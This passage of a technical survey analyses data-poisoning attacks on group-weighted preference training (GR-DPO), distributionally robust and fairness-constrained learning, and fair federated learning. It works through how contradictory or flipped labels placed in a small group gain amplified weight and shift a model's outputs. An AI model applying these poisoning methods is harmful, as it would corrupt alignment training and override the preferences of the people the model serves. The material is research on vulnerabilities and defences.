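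The label flips are stronger evidence than the deletions. Deleting a fifth of the data based on loss also removes honest examples that are merely difficult, which would help any method that concentrates on difficult examples. The researchers say the procedure isn't guaranteed to find only outliers. In the 2025 thesis, Zhai presents the flips as an answer to this objection. Zhai concludes from the chapter that performing well under a shift in the data is "extremely hard" and that heuristics such as reweighting call for caution.

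The damage on the original data was modest when Zhai and colleagues picked the best model from each run. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for plain training, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for χ²-DRO. On the celebrity photographs, where they guess that about 0.5% of the data is noise, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4%. Robust weighting can apparently work despite a little noise, and their method, DORO, improves on it by ignoring the examples with the highest losses.

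COMPAS probably overstates what would happen with group weights. A method that weights single examples can give a wrong label more weight than the right label next to it. If 20% of labels are flipped and each wrong label has four times the weight of a right one, the two sides have equal total weight, which pushes the model toward indifference. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) reports a very similar result, in which three methods that weight examples freely fell quickly to 50% accuracy in every group, the level of guessing, as label noise increased. A group weight multiplies all of a group's pairs equally, so a group with 80% correct labels still pulls the model in the correct direction on balance. An attacker has to supply enough opposite labels to cancel that pull, and can't rely on the weighting rule to amplify a few.

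But group tags also make the attacker's job easier in one respect. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) finds that methods that raise the weight of high-loss examples also raise the weight of mislabeled ones. It avoids this by allowing extra weight only for sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out. This works against randomly scattered errors, which share no such rule, but not against an attacker's pairs, which all carry the same group tag.

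The main counterevidence comes from *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which trained image classifiers with 10% and 20% of labels corrupted. Giving extra weight to high-loss examples still worked better than giving extra weight to random ones. The proposed explanation is that a mislabeled image has a high loss only some of the time, so wrong labels rarely dominate the selection for long, whereas examples from neglected groups have a high loss throughout. This is a reasonable defense of methods that choose examples afresh in each batch. It is weaker for GR-DPO, which adds up the losses of a whole group, so that the fluctuations of individual pairs largely average out.

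Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested group DRO itself. When they flipped 30% of labels across all groups, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on bird photographs, from 89.3% to 54.8% on celebrity photographs, and from 69.0% to 50.1% on online comments. Much of the fall came at low noise levels, and on the bird photographs 10% noise cut accuracy to 72.9%. Group DRO's accuracy therefore drops sharply when labels are wrong, but the test doesn't isolate the attack's mechanism, because equal noise raises every group's minimum loss by the same amount and the researchers give no results for plain training at the same noise levels. In a test much closer to the attack, they corrupted up to 60% of the labels in minority groups only, but they didn't include group DRO.

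## What the extra weight does to the trained model

A high training weight helps an attacker only if it changes the model's answers. No published experiment seems to have measured this for GR-DPO, but a toy model with a single contested comparison can be solved exactly. The results are derived from the loss formulas under the assumption that all groups share one margin, which GR-DPO only partly satisfies.

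### One group against everyone else

Suppose every group labels the same two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt identifies the group. One group, with 2% of the pairs, always prefers B, and everyone else always prefers A. Plain DPO settles at a margin of 3.89, where σ(margin) equals the share of labels for A, so the model predicts that 98% of people prefer A.

Worst-group training minimizes the higher of two losses, the majority's, −log σ(m), and the small group's, −log σ(−m). The small group's loss minus the majority's is exactly the margin m, so the small group is worst-off when the margin is positive and the majority is when it is negative. The higher loss is therefore lowest at a margin of zero, where the model predicts a 50/50 split. Group size does not appear in this calculation, so a group with 0.1% of the pairs would get the same result as one with 40%.

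At the tie, each side has half of the total weight, so a pair in the 2% group has a leverage of 25 and a majority pair has a leverage of 0.51. The small group can't push the margin below zero just by opposing the majority, because that would shift weight back to the majority.

At a zero margin, the trained model keeps the reference copy's preference, so the small group has in effect stopped the model from learning what training would otherwise have taught it, without making it learn the opposite preference.

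*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on this kind of influence, called population-bounded manipulability. Even if a group with population share w misreports its preferences, the probability that the model gives the group's favorite answer must not exceed γ₁·w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. In the strictest version γ₁ is 1, so a 2% group could get its answer at most 2% of the time. In the toy model, the group gets its answer 50% of the time if the reference copy is indifferent.

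They prove that standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method with a separate reward model) also breaks the limit for any choice of constants, but for a different reason. Without regularization, it always gives the answer with the most support, so a tiny shift between two nearly equal camps reverses the output.

DPO has a milder form of this problem. σ(margin) is only the model's prediction of what people prefer. By the definition of the margin, the model's odds of writing A rather than B are the reference copy's odds multiplied by exp(margin/β). At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 150. An attacker who can push the margin slightly past zero may therefore change most of the model's answers.

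### Getting past the tie

To make B win, the attacker has to keep the small group's loss above the majority's even once the model prefers B. This is easier with real datasets than the first example suggests, because they cover many questions and each one contributes little to the majority's loss.

Suppose that the model has a margin of +3 in favor of A, and that the majority's average loss is 0.25. Only 2% of the majority's pairs concern this comparison, and all of them favor A. Nearly all of the 0.25 then comes from other questions, and honest disagreement could account for it, since people who agree 93% of the time produce a loss of about that size. If that part stays fixed, the majority's average loss is

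L_maj(m) = 0.249 − 0.02 · log σ(m)

Moving the margin from +3 to −3 reverses the majority's answer but raises its average loss only from 0.25 to 0.31.

If the attacker's group contains only directional pairs for B, its loss starts at 3.05, so the group gains weight. This lowers the margin and, with it, the group's loss. At a margin of about −1.14, the group and the majority both have a loss of 0.28, and the margin stops falling. If it fell further, the majority would have the higher loss, and the weights would shift back toward the majority.

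The result changes if 80% of the group consists of contradictory pairs on unrelated prompts. Those pairs stay at their minimum average loss of 0.693 however the model ranks A and B. At a margin of −3, the group's average loss is 0.8 · 0.693 + 0.2 · 0.049, or 0.56, compared with 0.31 for the majority. The attacker's group still has the highest loss, so the objective does not restore the majority's answer.

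The table gives the margin at which each method would settle if the attacker's group held 2% of the dataset.

| Contradictory share of the attacker's group | Plain DPO | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | −1.14 |
| 20% | +0.20 | −1.61 |
| 40% | +0.49 | −2.93 |
| 60% | +0.90 | −8.3 |
| 80% | +1.59 | −15.3 |

Contradictory pairs only dilute the attack under plain DPO, but they strengthen it under worst-group training, even though they contain no information about A or B. They keep the group's weight high, which amplifies the effect of the directional pairs in the same group. A group made up entirely of contradictory pairs would also receive a high weight, but it would not change the model's preference between A and B.

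The first row also shows that an attack on a narrow target needs few pairs even without group weights. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the majority would have 196 pairs on this comparison and the attacker 200, which is enough for a tie under plain DPO. With the weighting rule, the attacker wins clearly instead of tying, and needs only 40 directional pairs instead of 200.

In a real run, the margin would stop well short of −15, because directional pairs pull less as the model learns to fit them. At a margin of −3, their pull factor is 0.05. With 80% contradictory pairs, the attacker's group needs about 9% of the total weight to hold the margin at zero and about 67% to hold it at −3. In the five-group example, with η = 0.01, the gap in loss would on average raise the group's weight from 0.20 to 0.67 within about 820 steps. How quickly the margin follows depends on the learning rate.

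An attacker who finds a group that is already divided may need to add only directional pairs, without the contradictory ones. If a group's honest members agree only 75% of the time, the average loss on their pairs cannot fall below 0.562. If directional pairs made up a fifth of that group, its average loss at a margin of −3 would be 0.46, still well above the majority's.

The effect of the extra distance depends on how much more probable the reference copy makes A than B. At β = 0.1, a margin of −1.14 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 90,000, so directional pairs alone would reverse nearly every answer if the reference copy gave A and B equal probability. But a language model's probabilities for two long responses can easily differ by more than a factor of 90,000. A margin of −3 multiplies the odds by about ten trillion, so contradictory pairs should help the attack most when the reference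 copy gives A a much higher probability than B.

### When the change stays inside the group

Groups can have different margins under GR-DPO because the prompt names the group. In the survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, every prompt began "Opinion of people in (country-name) on", followed by the question. With such prompts, a model could fit both sides in the first toy case. In the second, it could limit the attacker's answer to prompts that name the attacker's group.

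The weights affect the final result only because groups compete for the model's shared parameters. If the model could set its answers to each tagged prompt independently, training would minimize each group's loss separately, and multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. Ramesh and colleagues prove a closely related result. For a given reward function and a model with no restrictions on its answers, the best policy for the worst-off group is the same as the best policy for the average.

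Suppose training changes only the last layer of the network, and let d be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, computed with the group's name in the prompt. A training step on an attacker's pair moves the parameters along d_attacker, which changes the margin on another group's pair in proportion to the inner product of d_attacker and d_other. If the features don't depend on the group's name, the two vectors are the same and the toy model applies in full. If the vectors are perpendicular, there is no spillover to the other group. If half of each vector's squared length comes from the question and half from the country's name, the other country's margin moves half as far as the attacker's. When training changes the whole network, the same relationship holds approximately for small steps, with the gradient of the margin in place of d.

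Spillover to other groups may not last, because training on their own pairs about the same question pushes the margins on those pairs back up. This correction is slow while the attacker's group holds most of the weight, and it doesn't happen if no other group has data on the question. An attacker who wants to affect every group would therefore do best to target a subject that only the poisoned group covers, such as a new product or an obscure claim.

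Tags offer little protection when the groups are subjects such as math or chemistry, because each subject usually has its own prompts. An attacker who controls part of the chemistry data doesn't need the effect to spread beyond the chemistry group, because users' chemistry questions already fall within it.

The model's behavior is harder to predict on prompts without a tag, which are common because most people don't begin a question by naming their country. GR-DPO trains only on tagged prompts, so its objective doesn't determine how the model responds to untagged ones. That depends on how the network generalizes, and no published test seems to have measured this for a model with a poisoned group.

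### The cost of wasted weight

Contradictory pairs take weight from other groups whether or not the prompts have tags, so an attacker who only wants to sabotage training doesn't need spillover.

In the worked example, the leverage of a pair in the other groups falls from 0.82 to 0.07 over 1,000 steps. In that time, those groups get about as much training as 390 steps of plain DPO would have given them. The next 1,000 steps add the equivalent of only 18 more, and the total never exceeds about 410. The damage also sustains itself, because the groups that have stopped learning still have a lower loss than the contradictory group, which therefore keeps the extra weight.

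This calculation assumes that the size of an update is proportional to the weight. But Ramesh and colleagues trained the language model with AdamW, which rescales updates by the size of recent gradients. If contradictory labels arrive in the same batch and their gradients cancel, this rescaling would restore some of the training that the other groups lost. If they arrive one at a time, their large gradients would dominate the recent average and shrink the other groups' updates further. The harm could therefore be smaller or larger than calculated.

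Ramesh and colleagues warn that the worst-group objective can reduce average performance even with honest data. Their optional remedy gives each group a weight of (1 − χ)·μ_g + χ·α_g, where μ_g is a fixed weight, α_g is the adaptive weight, and χ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the adaptive weight counts. With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, a contradictory group could take at most 60% of the total, so the other groups would keep learning at about 40% of the plain rate. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

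### How a strategic labeler can exploit worst-off training

The closest theory concerns people who label dishonestly to get a model they like better. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. They study a simplified setting in which each response has known features and each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those features. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whichever group has the lowest reward, isn't strategyproof.

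The proof uses two labelers, two features and two responses. Response *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and response *b* has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares about both equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2).

| | Reward from *a* | Reward from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, as reported in the lie | 0 | 3/4 |

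With honest labels, the lowest reward is 1/2 under *a* and 3/8 under *b*, so the method chooses *a*. Labeler 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights (1, −1). Labeler 1 now appears to get a low reward from *a*, so the method switches to *b*. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while labeler 2's falls to 3/8.

The proof covers models that always give the same response. If the model can mix responses, the optimal model under the method after the lie gives *b* about 57% of the time, which still raises labeler 1's true reward to 0.64. In both cases, the lie works by making one party look worse off than it is. Contradictory labels have a similar effect in GR-DPO, although they raise a group's loss instead of lowering its reward.

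Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic labeler can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad, but only for a different method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximizes total reward using cautious estimates and doesn't favor the worst-off. In their example, all labelers but one care mildly about the first feature, the remaining labeler cares about the second, and nobody cares about the third. Response *a* is strong in the first feature, while *b* has a lot of the third and a little of the second.

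The lone labeler falsely claims to care about the third feature at the maximum strength of 10. This equals the combined strength of the other ten labelers, who are honest and have strength 1 each. The proof sets the features so that *b* wins narrowly. The liar gains only the trace of the second feature, while everyone else loses nearly everything.

This is a worst case that depends on the honest labelers having weak preferences and on a response that is rich in an irrelevant feature. The example also doesn't carry over to MaxMin-RLHF. If MaxMin-RLHF could mix responses, it would choose *b* almost every time even with honest labels, because *b* is the only response that gives the lone labeler anything. The published proofs therefore show that worst-off training can be manipulated, but not that one labeler can ruin it.

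### The median remedy and its cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any fully strategyproof training method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total reward. They treat the training method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can serve some labelers very badly, and more data doesn't help.

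One proposed method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeler's feature weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable estimates within those margins. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If ten of eleven labelers dislike a feature, the eleventh can't make the median positive by claiming to like it a hundred times as strongly.

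The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the model can adjust each feature's average level independently of the others. In that case, only the sign of each median matters, so labelers can't gain by trading one feature against another. Real responses often break this assumption, since an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible.

Under the assumption, the most that a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person. It also depends on how well the labeled examples cover every policy that the method might choose, including bad ones. The remedy adds some error even when everyone is honest. One part of the error bound comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of labelers. Another part grows with k/√n, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four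 times as many labels to keep that part the same.

The remedy would also defeat the purpose of group weights. If everyone else dislikes a feature, a 2% group that likes it has no effect on the median, so this would block a small group of attackers but also leave an honest minority of the same size without influence.

### When lying stops paying

Ordinary pooled training may be safer than these results suggest. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyze RLHF that ignores who gave each label. They assume that preferences depend linearly on known features and that the training questions match those the model faces in use. They then prove that the trained model gives each person the same average welfare as a procedure that answers each question by picking a random labeler and copying that person's choice.

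When labels are noisy, a labeler always gains by exaggerating. Someone who prefers A by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale would honestly choose A about 62% of the time, and could raise that to 100% by always choosing A. But if that person supplies 2% of the labels, this raises A's overall share by less than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who prefers A by 5 already chooses it 99.3% of the time and has almost nothing to gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible gain from manipulation shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive, and that pooled training becomes strategyproof in the limit.

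Copying a random labeler can still be a poor way to make decisions, and its welfare loss provably has no upper bound in the worst case. The measured loss was limited on four datasets of real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where the extreme disagreements in the proof didn't occur.

The reassuring result holds only if labelers can't change their own weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues state this condition for the random-labeler procedure, where honesty is the best policy only if the weights don't depend on what people report. Adaptive group weights violate this condition. Under pooled training, an annotator who gives opposite answers to the same question wastes both labels, but under GR-DPO those labels raise the group's loss, which increases the weight of every other pair in the group. An attacker can do this while being perfectly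 decisive on the target question, by giving contradictory answers to all the others.

Auctions have a similar weakness. An and Du describe research in which bidders learned to exploit the way sellers adjusted auction rules to past bids, without fully knowing how the sellers made the adjustments. If the same holds for preference training, an attacker may only need to see how earlier labels changed later models, without knowing the weighting rule.

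## Experiments and bounds on poison in small groups

Calculations from loss formulas can't show how a real network reacts when poison receives extra weight. The closest measurements come from image classification. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of two methods that give more weight to neglected images.

### Poison that looks like a minority

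The experiments used the bird and celebrity photographs on which Sagawa and colleagues had tested group DRO. Both datasets contain a misleading shortcut. Most waterbirds appear against water, for example, so a model can learn to judge the bird by its background and then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the bird images, and blond men, the equivalent group in the celebrity set, make up 0.9%. The poison was about as common, at 1% of the training data in most tests and 2% in one.

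Just Train Twice (JTT) and GEORGE do not need group tags. JTT trains a heavily regularized model, collects the training images it misclassifies, and then trains a second model on data that repeats each of those images many times. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters the images of each class by the model's internal representations, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried three attacks. A backdoor attack stamps a white square on some images and gives them a wrong label, so that the model learns to misclassify any image with the square. A subpopulation attack flips the labels on ordinary images from one group to lower the model's accuracy on that group. Gradient matching leaves the labels correct but alters the images slightly to make the model misclassify five chosen test images.

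The two methods selected between 98.2% and 100% of the poison for extra weight, compared with between 93.4% and 96.7% of the smallest genuine group and at most 12.5% of the majority groups. The experimenters then repeated each test but kept the poison out of the selected set.

| Method and data | Attack | Success with the method as designed | Success with poison kept out of the selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
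| JTT, celebrities | Backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| JTT, birds | Backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| JTT, birds | Subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| JTT, birds | Gradient matching | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| GEORGE, birds | Backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Backdoor success is the share of correctly classified test images that the model misclassifies once the square is added. For the subpopulation attack, success is the relative drop in accuracy on the target group. The gradient-matching result means little because the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is a single image across five target images and three runs.

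The subpopulation attack is the most similar to contradictory labels, because its images look like honest ones but carry the opposite label. It also did the most general damage, though it used twice as much poison as the other attacks. Accuracy on all bird photographs was 66.0% when the poison was amplified and 90.8% when the poison stayed out of the selected set.

### How much weight the poison gained

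On the bird photographs, JTT counted each selected image 100 times. The poison's leverage was much lower than 100 because JTT also selected about 5% of the majority images, which are far more numerous. Based on the published group sizes and selection rates for the backdoor test, the poison's share of the training set grew from 1% to about 11%, a leverage of 11. On the celebrity photographs, where JTT counted each selected image 50 times, the same calculation gives a leverage of about 7.5.

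These values are modest compared with the worked example with five groups, where a pair in the small group has a leverage of 10 before any loss has accumulated. The attack with the lower leverage was far more successful, probably because 1% of the celebrity photographs is about 1,600 images and 1% of the bird photographs is only 48.

The table overstates the effect of amplification because its right-hand column doesn't show how the attacks would do without any reweighting. When the experimenters kept poison out of the selected set, it stayed in the training data, but the selected images still counted 50 or 100 times. Each poisoned image therefore had a leverage of about 0.12 on the birds and 0.16 on the celebrities, compared with 1 under plain training.

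For the subpopulation attack on the celebrity photographs, an appendix does compare JTT with plain training.

| Poison share | Attack success, JTT | Attack success, plain training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 81.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 46.8% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

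This is the best evidence that reweighting itself helps an attacker. Poison hardly affected plain training at any amount, but at 2% it removed nearly all of JTT's advantage for the worst-off group. Small amounts did little harm, and 0.05%, or about 80 images, had no visible effect.

More weight didn't always make the attack stronger. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues counted selected bird images 20 times instead of 100, the poison's share of the training set fell from about 11% to 8%, but backdoor success rose from 20.4% to 66.6%. They call this surprising and don't explain it. The outcome depends on both the poison's leverage and what else the method amplifies.

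Replacing the 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised backdoor success on the bird data from 20.4% to 70.6%. The only test on language used another reweighting method, AFR, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. With 1% poison, the subpopulation attack had a success rate of 14.4% under AFR and 5.3% under plain training. The caption for these results names the celebrity data, but the text and the accuracy figures suggest they come from MultiNLI.

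### The impossibility theorem

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison has a higher loss than any genuine minority. They consider a first-stage model that assigns each image a probability for each of two classes. Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 on the easiest group. If an attacker copies images from that group and flips their labels, the false labels get an average of 0.05, because the two probabilities sum to 1. A neglected minority whose correct labels get an average of 0.40 still fits the model much better than this poison.

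The argument holds only if the model gives the easiest group's correct labels a higher average probability than any group's flipped labels. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can usually add only a little poison, not enough to change what the model has learned from the clean images.

The theorem extends this from averages to individual images. If μ_c is the average probability for the minority's labels, μ_p is the average for the poison's labels, and both vary around their averages with the same standard deviation σ, then a random minority image has a lower loss than a random poisoned image with probability above 1 − ε, provided that

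σ ≤ √( 1/√(1−ε) − 1 ) · (μ_c − μ_p) / 2

The two images must also be independent. With averages of 0.40 and 0.05, a guarantee of 90% requires a standard deviation of at most 0.04. Real images in a poorly fitted group probably vary much more, so the theorem describes an unusual case.

The "impossibility" result is also weaker than its name suggests. A rule that boosts every image above some loss will boost the poison along with the minority. But the proof places a cutoff halfway between the two groups' average losses, with most of the poison on one side and most of the minority on the other. A trainer who knew that cutoff could boost moderately high losses and ignore the highest ones, much as DORO does, although in practice nobody knows where it lies.

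Contradictory preference pairs would defeat a rule that ignores the highest losses for a different reason. Each pair has a loss of 0.693 at a zero margin, while each honest minority label in the 100-label example has a loss of 2.303. The rule would remove the minority first and keep the poison.

A further test on the celebrity photographs agrees with the theorem. Backdoor poison made from men who aren't blond, the group with the lowest average loss, succeeded 97.7% of the time, while poison made from blond men, the group with the highest, succeeded only 0.1%. A likely reason is that the model already tends to classify blond men as not blond, so the flipped label matches its prediction and the loss stays low. An attacker can still benefit without knowing the groups, since poison made from a whole class, regardless of group, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

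### What carries over to declared groups

Of the two methods, GEORGE is closer to GR-DPO because its second stage is group DRO. Backdoor success under GEORGE rose from 15.8% with 1% poison to 52.5% with 2%, but was only 0.7% when the experimenters kept the poison out of the boosted cluster. This is direct evidence that group DRO can strengthen an attack once poison gets into a small group.

Attackers should find it easier to get poison into a group when groups are declared. In the image experiments, the poison had to resemble a minority closely enough for an algorithm to select it, but with declared groups it needs only the right tag.

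The experiments provide much less evidence on whether poison can keep gaining weight. JTT fixes its weights before it trains the second model, so a high loss during that training brings no further weight. GEORGE does update its weights, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues don't report how those weights changed. A network can learn to fit backdoor images completely, because the white square marks the images that have the wrong label. Their loss can therefore fall as the model learns them, like that of directional pairs. Nobody seems to have run GEORGE or group DRO with exact contradictory copies in a small group, which would test the loss floor.

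### Earlier attacks on fairness constraints

Research on poisoning small groups began with training methods that don't use loss-based weights. One such method looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint, which limits how differently the model may treat two groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a constraint called equalized odds. It requires the two groups to have the same error rate, within a tolerance δ, both among people whose true label is positive and among those whose true label is negative.

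The attacks targeted simple linear classifiers trained on COMPAS, the reoffending data that Zhai and colleagues also used. Results were similar on a second dataset. The attacker could add genuine records chosen to do harm and, in a stronger version, could also flip their labels. An algorithm chose each record by how much it would raise the model's loss and widen the gap between the groups.

The most effective version placed most of its poison in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. Models trained without a constraint learned almost none of these poisoned records. When the poison was a tenth the size of the clean data, models with a tolerance of 0.01 matched the poison's labels on about 20% of the poisoned records, and this rose to almost 40% when the amount of poison doubled. With the doubled amount, their accuracy on clean test data was close to that of a model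 that gives everyone the same answer. Under the constraint, the white majority was harmed most, because the model had to perform worse on the majority to match its results on the minority, whose data the poison had distorted.

The constraint also failed to keep the gap between the groups small on test data. When the poison was a tenth the size of the clean data and had no false labels, a model that met the 0.01 tolerance in training had a test gap of 0.37. An unconstrained model had a test gap of 0.21 without poison and 0.26 under an attack designed for unconstrained models.

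These results are better evidence of where an attacker should put poison than of how little poison an attack needs. The minority made up 39% of the training data, and the attacks added 10% to 20%. Chang and colleagues had also removed the hardest records from the clean data, because models did barely better on the original data than guessing the most common label.

The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (2025) estimates how much new records in each group would widen the gap, then poisons the group with the larger effect. Small groups can be easier targets even without any constraint or group weights. *RPP* (2026) reports that on images of handwritten digits, the same number of backdoor examples succeeded more often as the classes became more unequal in size.

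### A bound that grows as the group shrinks

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove how much unfairness an attacker can force on any learning method. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, such as loan approvals, and call a difference of zero demographic parity. The rarer group makes up a share P₀ of the population. The attacker controls a randomly chosen share α of the records and may replace them with anything.

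They show that for some learning problems the attacker can, with probability at least one half, add to this gap by at least

min( α / (2·P₀), 1 )

With 1% corruption and a 5% group, the extra gap is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The same corruption adds 25 points for a 2% group, but only one point if the groups are equal in size. The resulting model can still be as accurate as any available, so someone who checks only its accuracy would see nothing wrong.

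The proof of a closely related result, in which accuracy also suffers, constructs two possible populations with different correct classifiers. In the 5% case, the populations differ only in two rare kinds of record, which together make up about 1% of each. The attacker adds records of the same kinds with the labels and groups swapped, which makes the two corrupted datasets look identical. The learner must then choose between the correct classifier, which approves about 10% of the minority, and the wrong one, which approves none, and it cannot tell them apart however much data it has.

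Like leverage, the factor α/P₀ arises because a fixed amount of poison makes up a larger share of a smaller group, and any method that treats the group separately has to rely on that distorted sample. Because the bound covers every learning method, including plain training, it is evidence that small groups are vulnerable to poison, but it can't show that adaptive weights make them more so.

Konstantinov and Lampert also give two learning methods whose excess unfairness grows no faster than α/P₀, so the bound has the right form. However, the constants are so large that with 1% corruption and a 5% group, the guarantee exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, so it is uninformative. They add that their results assume a single dataset of unknown quality, and that even a small verified dataset can help.

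An attacker who can change only group tags has less power. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) let the attacker see all the data and change the tags on any share η of it. Their method keeps accuracy within 2η of the best fair classifier's. It loses fairness by at most order η/λ, where λ is the best fair classifier's lowest rate in any group, such as its rate of positive decisions. They also construct a case in which an older distributionally robust method, designed to handle wrong tags, has accuracy close to 50%.

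### What randomization can restore

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) give the main reply to Konstantinov and Lampert in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the classifier sometimes ignore its decision and answer at random. If poison makes the small group's approval rate look too high, the classifier can randomly reject some of the group's members until the rates match, without changing its decisions for everyone else.

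For demographic parity, this provably changes at most 2α/(1−α) of all decisions, or about 2% when α is 1%. The loss in accuracy is then of the same order as for a model without a fairness constraint. However, the classifier satisfies parity on the corrupted data, so it may still be unfair to the real population. By the paper's formula, 1% corruption can shift the apparent approval rate of a 5% group by up to 17 percentage points.

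Randomness can help even without groups. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that randomness halves the unavoidable error under the same kind of corruption, from about 1% to 0.5% when α is 1%.

Randomization helps less with other constraints. If the constraint is equal approval rates among people whose true label is positive, the loss in accuracy grows as √α. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. For equalized odds, Blum and colleagues prove that randomization can't protect the model. Their proof uses the same method as an attacker who copies every honest preference pair and reverses the label on the copy.

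Suppose the small group makes up no more than a share α of the data. The attacker adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. No classifier can now tell positives from negatives in that group, so it approves both at the same rate p. Equalized odds then forces it to approve positives and negatives in the majority at rate p as well. If half the majority is positive, its error rate is

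(1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2

The majority gets decisions no better than coin flips although its own data are clean.

Suppose contradictory labels hold the small group's error at 50% and the model could reach 5% on the majority. Equalized odds would require the majority's error to rise to 50%. Worst-group training wouldn't, because its objective depends only on the highest error, which is 50% whether the majority's is 5% or 50%. For the same reason, the objective doesn't reward lowering the majority's error. The majority is harmed only because training gives it too little weight, as in the five-group example.

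Blum and colleagues report strong negative results for several goals, including worst-group error, but they treat that goal only briefly and informally in an appendix. They argue that an attacker can always keep the error of a tiny group high, and conclude that the goal "seems incompatible with malicious noise". Their argument shows that a trainer can't guarantee a low worst-group error on poisoned data, but not how much accuracy the other groups would lose.

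## Loss inflation in fair federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, some or all of the clients train it briefly on their own data, and the server combines the changes they send back.

The standard method, FedAvg, gives each client a fixed weight, often in proportion to its amount of data. The resulting model can perform poorly for clients with unusual data, so some newer methods give more weight to clients with high loss. The image experiments left open whether a loss that stays high during training keeps attracting weight, and attacks on these newer methods provide evidence on that question.

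### Clients in place of groups

Agnostic federated learning (AFL) minimizes the loss of the worst-off client. This is GR-DPO's objective with clients in place of declared groups, so a client with very little data can receive all the weight.

q-fair federated learning shifts weight more gently. If f_i(w) is the loss of model w on client i's data, it minimizes the average of f_i(w)^(q+1) / (q+1). The gradient of this expression is the average of f_i^q · ∇f_i, so each client's weight is proportional to its loss to the power q. With q = 0 every client counts equally, and as q grows the method approaches AFL.

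If clients trained with DPO, a client with evenly split labels would have a loss of 0.693. If the other clients had a loss of 0.293, its weight would be 2.4 times theirs with q = 1 and 74 times theirs with q = 5. This ratio depends only on the current losses, so it doesn't compound from step to step as it does in GR-DPO. But it still rises as the other clients improve. With q = 1, it would reach about 14 if their loss fell to 0.05.

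Clients and declared groups differ mainly in who measures the loss. A federated client computes its own loss on data the server can't see, so a dishonest client can report any number.

### Adding a constant to the loss

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, argue that this makes AFL easy to manipulate. A client that adds a large enough constant to its loss always appears worst-off, so AFL trains for that client alone. The constant changes the client's weight but not its gradient, so the client can still train honestly and send an honest update. The argument also applies to q-fair learning, though the effect is weaker when q is small.

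They tested this on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with a simple linear classifier and two clients. One client held the records of 413 people with a PhD, or 1.3% of the data, and the other held the remaining 32,148 records. The PhD client added various constants to its loss.

| Method | Overall accuracy, no attack | Overall accuracy, largest constant | Accuracy on PhDs, no attack | Accuracy on PhDs, largest constant |
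|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 83.3% | 81.9% | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| q-fair, q = 5 | 83.3% | 81.1% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| q-fair, q = 2 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 76.5% | 75.7% |
| q-fair, q = 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
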